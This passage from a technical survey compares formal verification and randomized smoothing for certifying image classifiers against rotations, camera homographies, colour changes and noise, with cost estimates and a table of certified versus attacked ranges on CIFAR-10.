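Every change in the table has one parameter except the shift, which has two. Cohen and colleagues say that compositions fit the same mathematical framework, but they don't work out or test any.

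### A moving camera

A camera that turns or moves changes the picture in ways that rotating the image can't reproduce. If the scene is a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway, the views before and after the movement are related by a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight but allows perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive this homography from the camera's three angles and three coordinates, so one formula covers any combination of the six movements.

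The new difficulty is a division by depth. For a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u takes its value from column

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the centre column. With a focal length of 100, a turn of 10 degrees moves the source of the centre column by 17.6 pixels and that of a column 50 pixels to the right by 24.2. The limit on how fast a pixel can change, which DeepG's second step also needs, fails if the denominator reaches zero. Durand and colleagues work out limits that take this division into account.

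Their method encloses each pixel's curve between chains of line segments, which follow a bend more closely than single lines do. They report run times up to 89% faster and bounds up to 7% tighter than earlier work with such chains. They also applied the method to a runway classifier and found it had weaknesses to camera motion. The method assumes a mostly flat scene in which nothing nearby hides the surface as the camera moves. The example they derive in full varies only the sideways angle, though the general formula allows all six movements.

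### The cost of another parameter

Each added transformation parameter multiplies the work of verification. Super-DeepG split the rotation range into about 250 pieces for MNIST. With d parameters and N pieces for each, it has to check N^d cells, so two parameters would require 62,500 cells and five would require nearly a trillion. Using fewer pieces saves time but loosens the linear bounds, so the proof fails on more images.

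The verifier must also split the perturbation interval, because straight lines fit well only over a narrow range. Cohen and colleagues split the 20-degree range on CIFAR-10 into 20 parts and proved robustness on each part separately. Splitting each of five parameters into 20 parts would require 3.2 million proofs per image.

When the attacker can change more parameters, smoothing mainly requires the correct class to win a larger share of the votes. For resolvable changes, the number of random copies can stay at 100,000 however many changes the attacker combines, but the combined strength is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. If the attacker may move each parameter by one standard deviation, and the parameters add, the correct class needs 84% of the votes for one parameter, 92% for two and 98% for four. The base classifier must reach these shares on copies with all the random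 changes applied at once.

This advantage disappears when two of the changes involve interpolation. Combining rotation with scaling, for example, would require a grid of angles and sizes. With 556 values of each, the grid would contain about 309,000 images. Testing up to 10,000 noisy copies of each image would take up to about three billion runs of the network for one picture. Li and colleagues tested compositions that contain rotation or scaling, but never both.

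### Certified and attacked ranges

For CIFAR-10, the table compares the intervals that Hsiung and colleagues attack with the widest intervals that Li and colleagues certify as part of a composition.

| Change | Attacked | Certified in a composition |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±10° | ±30°, with brightness |
| Brightness | ±0.2 | ±0.4, with contrast |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.4, with brightness |
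| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 | not tested |
| Hue | full colour wheel | not tested |
| Noise | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.05, with rotation and brightness |

The proofs cover wider ranges of rotation, brightness and contrast than the attacks do, but only for two or three changes at a time and without clipping. TSS certifies 61.4% accuracy for rotation with brightness, which is a lower bound for a narrow set of changes. GAT's 66.6% under the semantic attack is an upper bound for a broader set, so comparing them doesn't show which model is more robust.

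The noise covered by the certificate is far weaker than the noise used in the attacks. L-infinity noise of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, about 35 times the certified budget.

Smoothing can handle larger networks than verification because it needs only the network's outputs, while verification has to follow the computation through every layer. Li and colleagues could therefore apply smoothing to full ImageNet models, which took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image. The CIFAR-10 network that Super-DeepG verifies has three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 0.67 million weights, compared with more than 20 million in the ResNet-50 that Hsiung and colleagues attack and defend.
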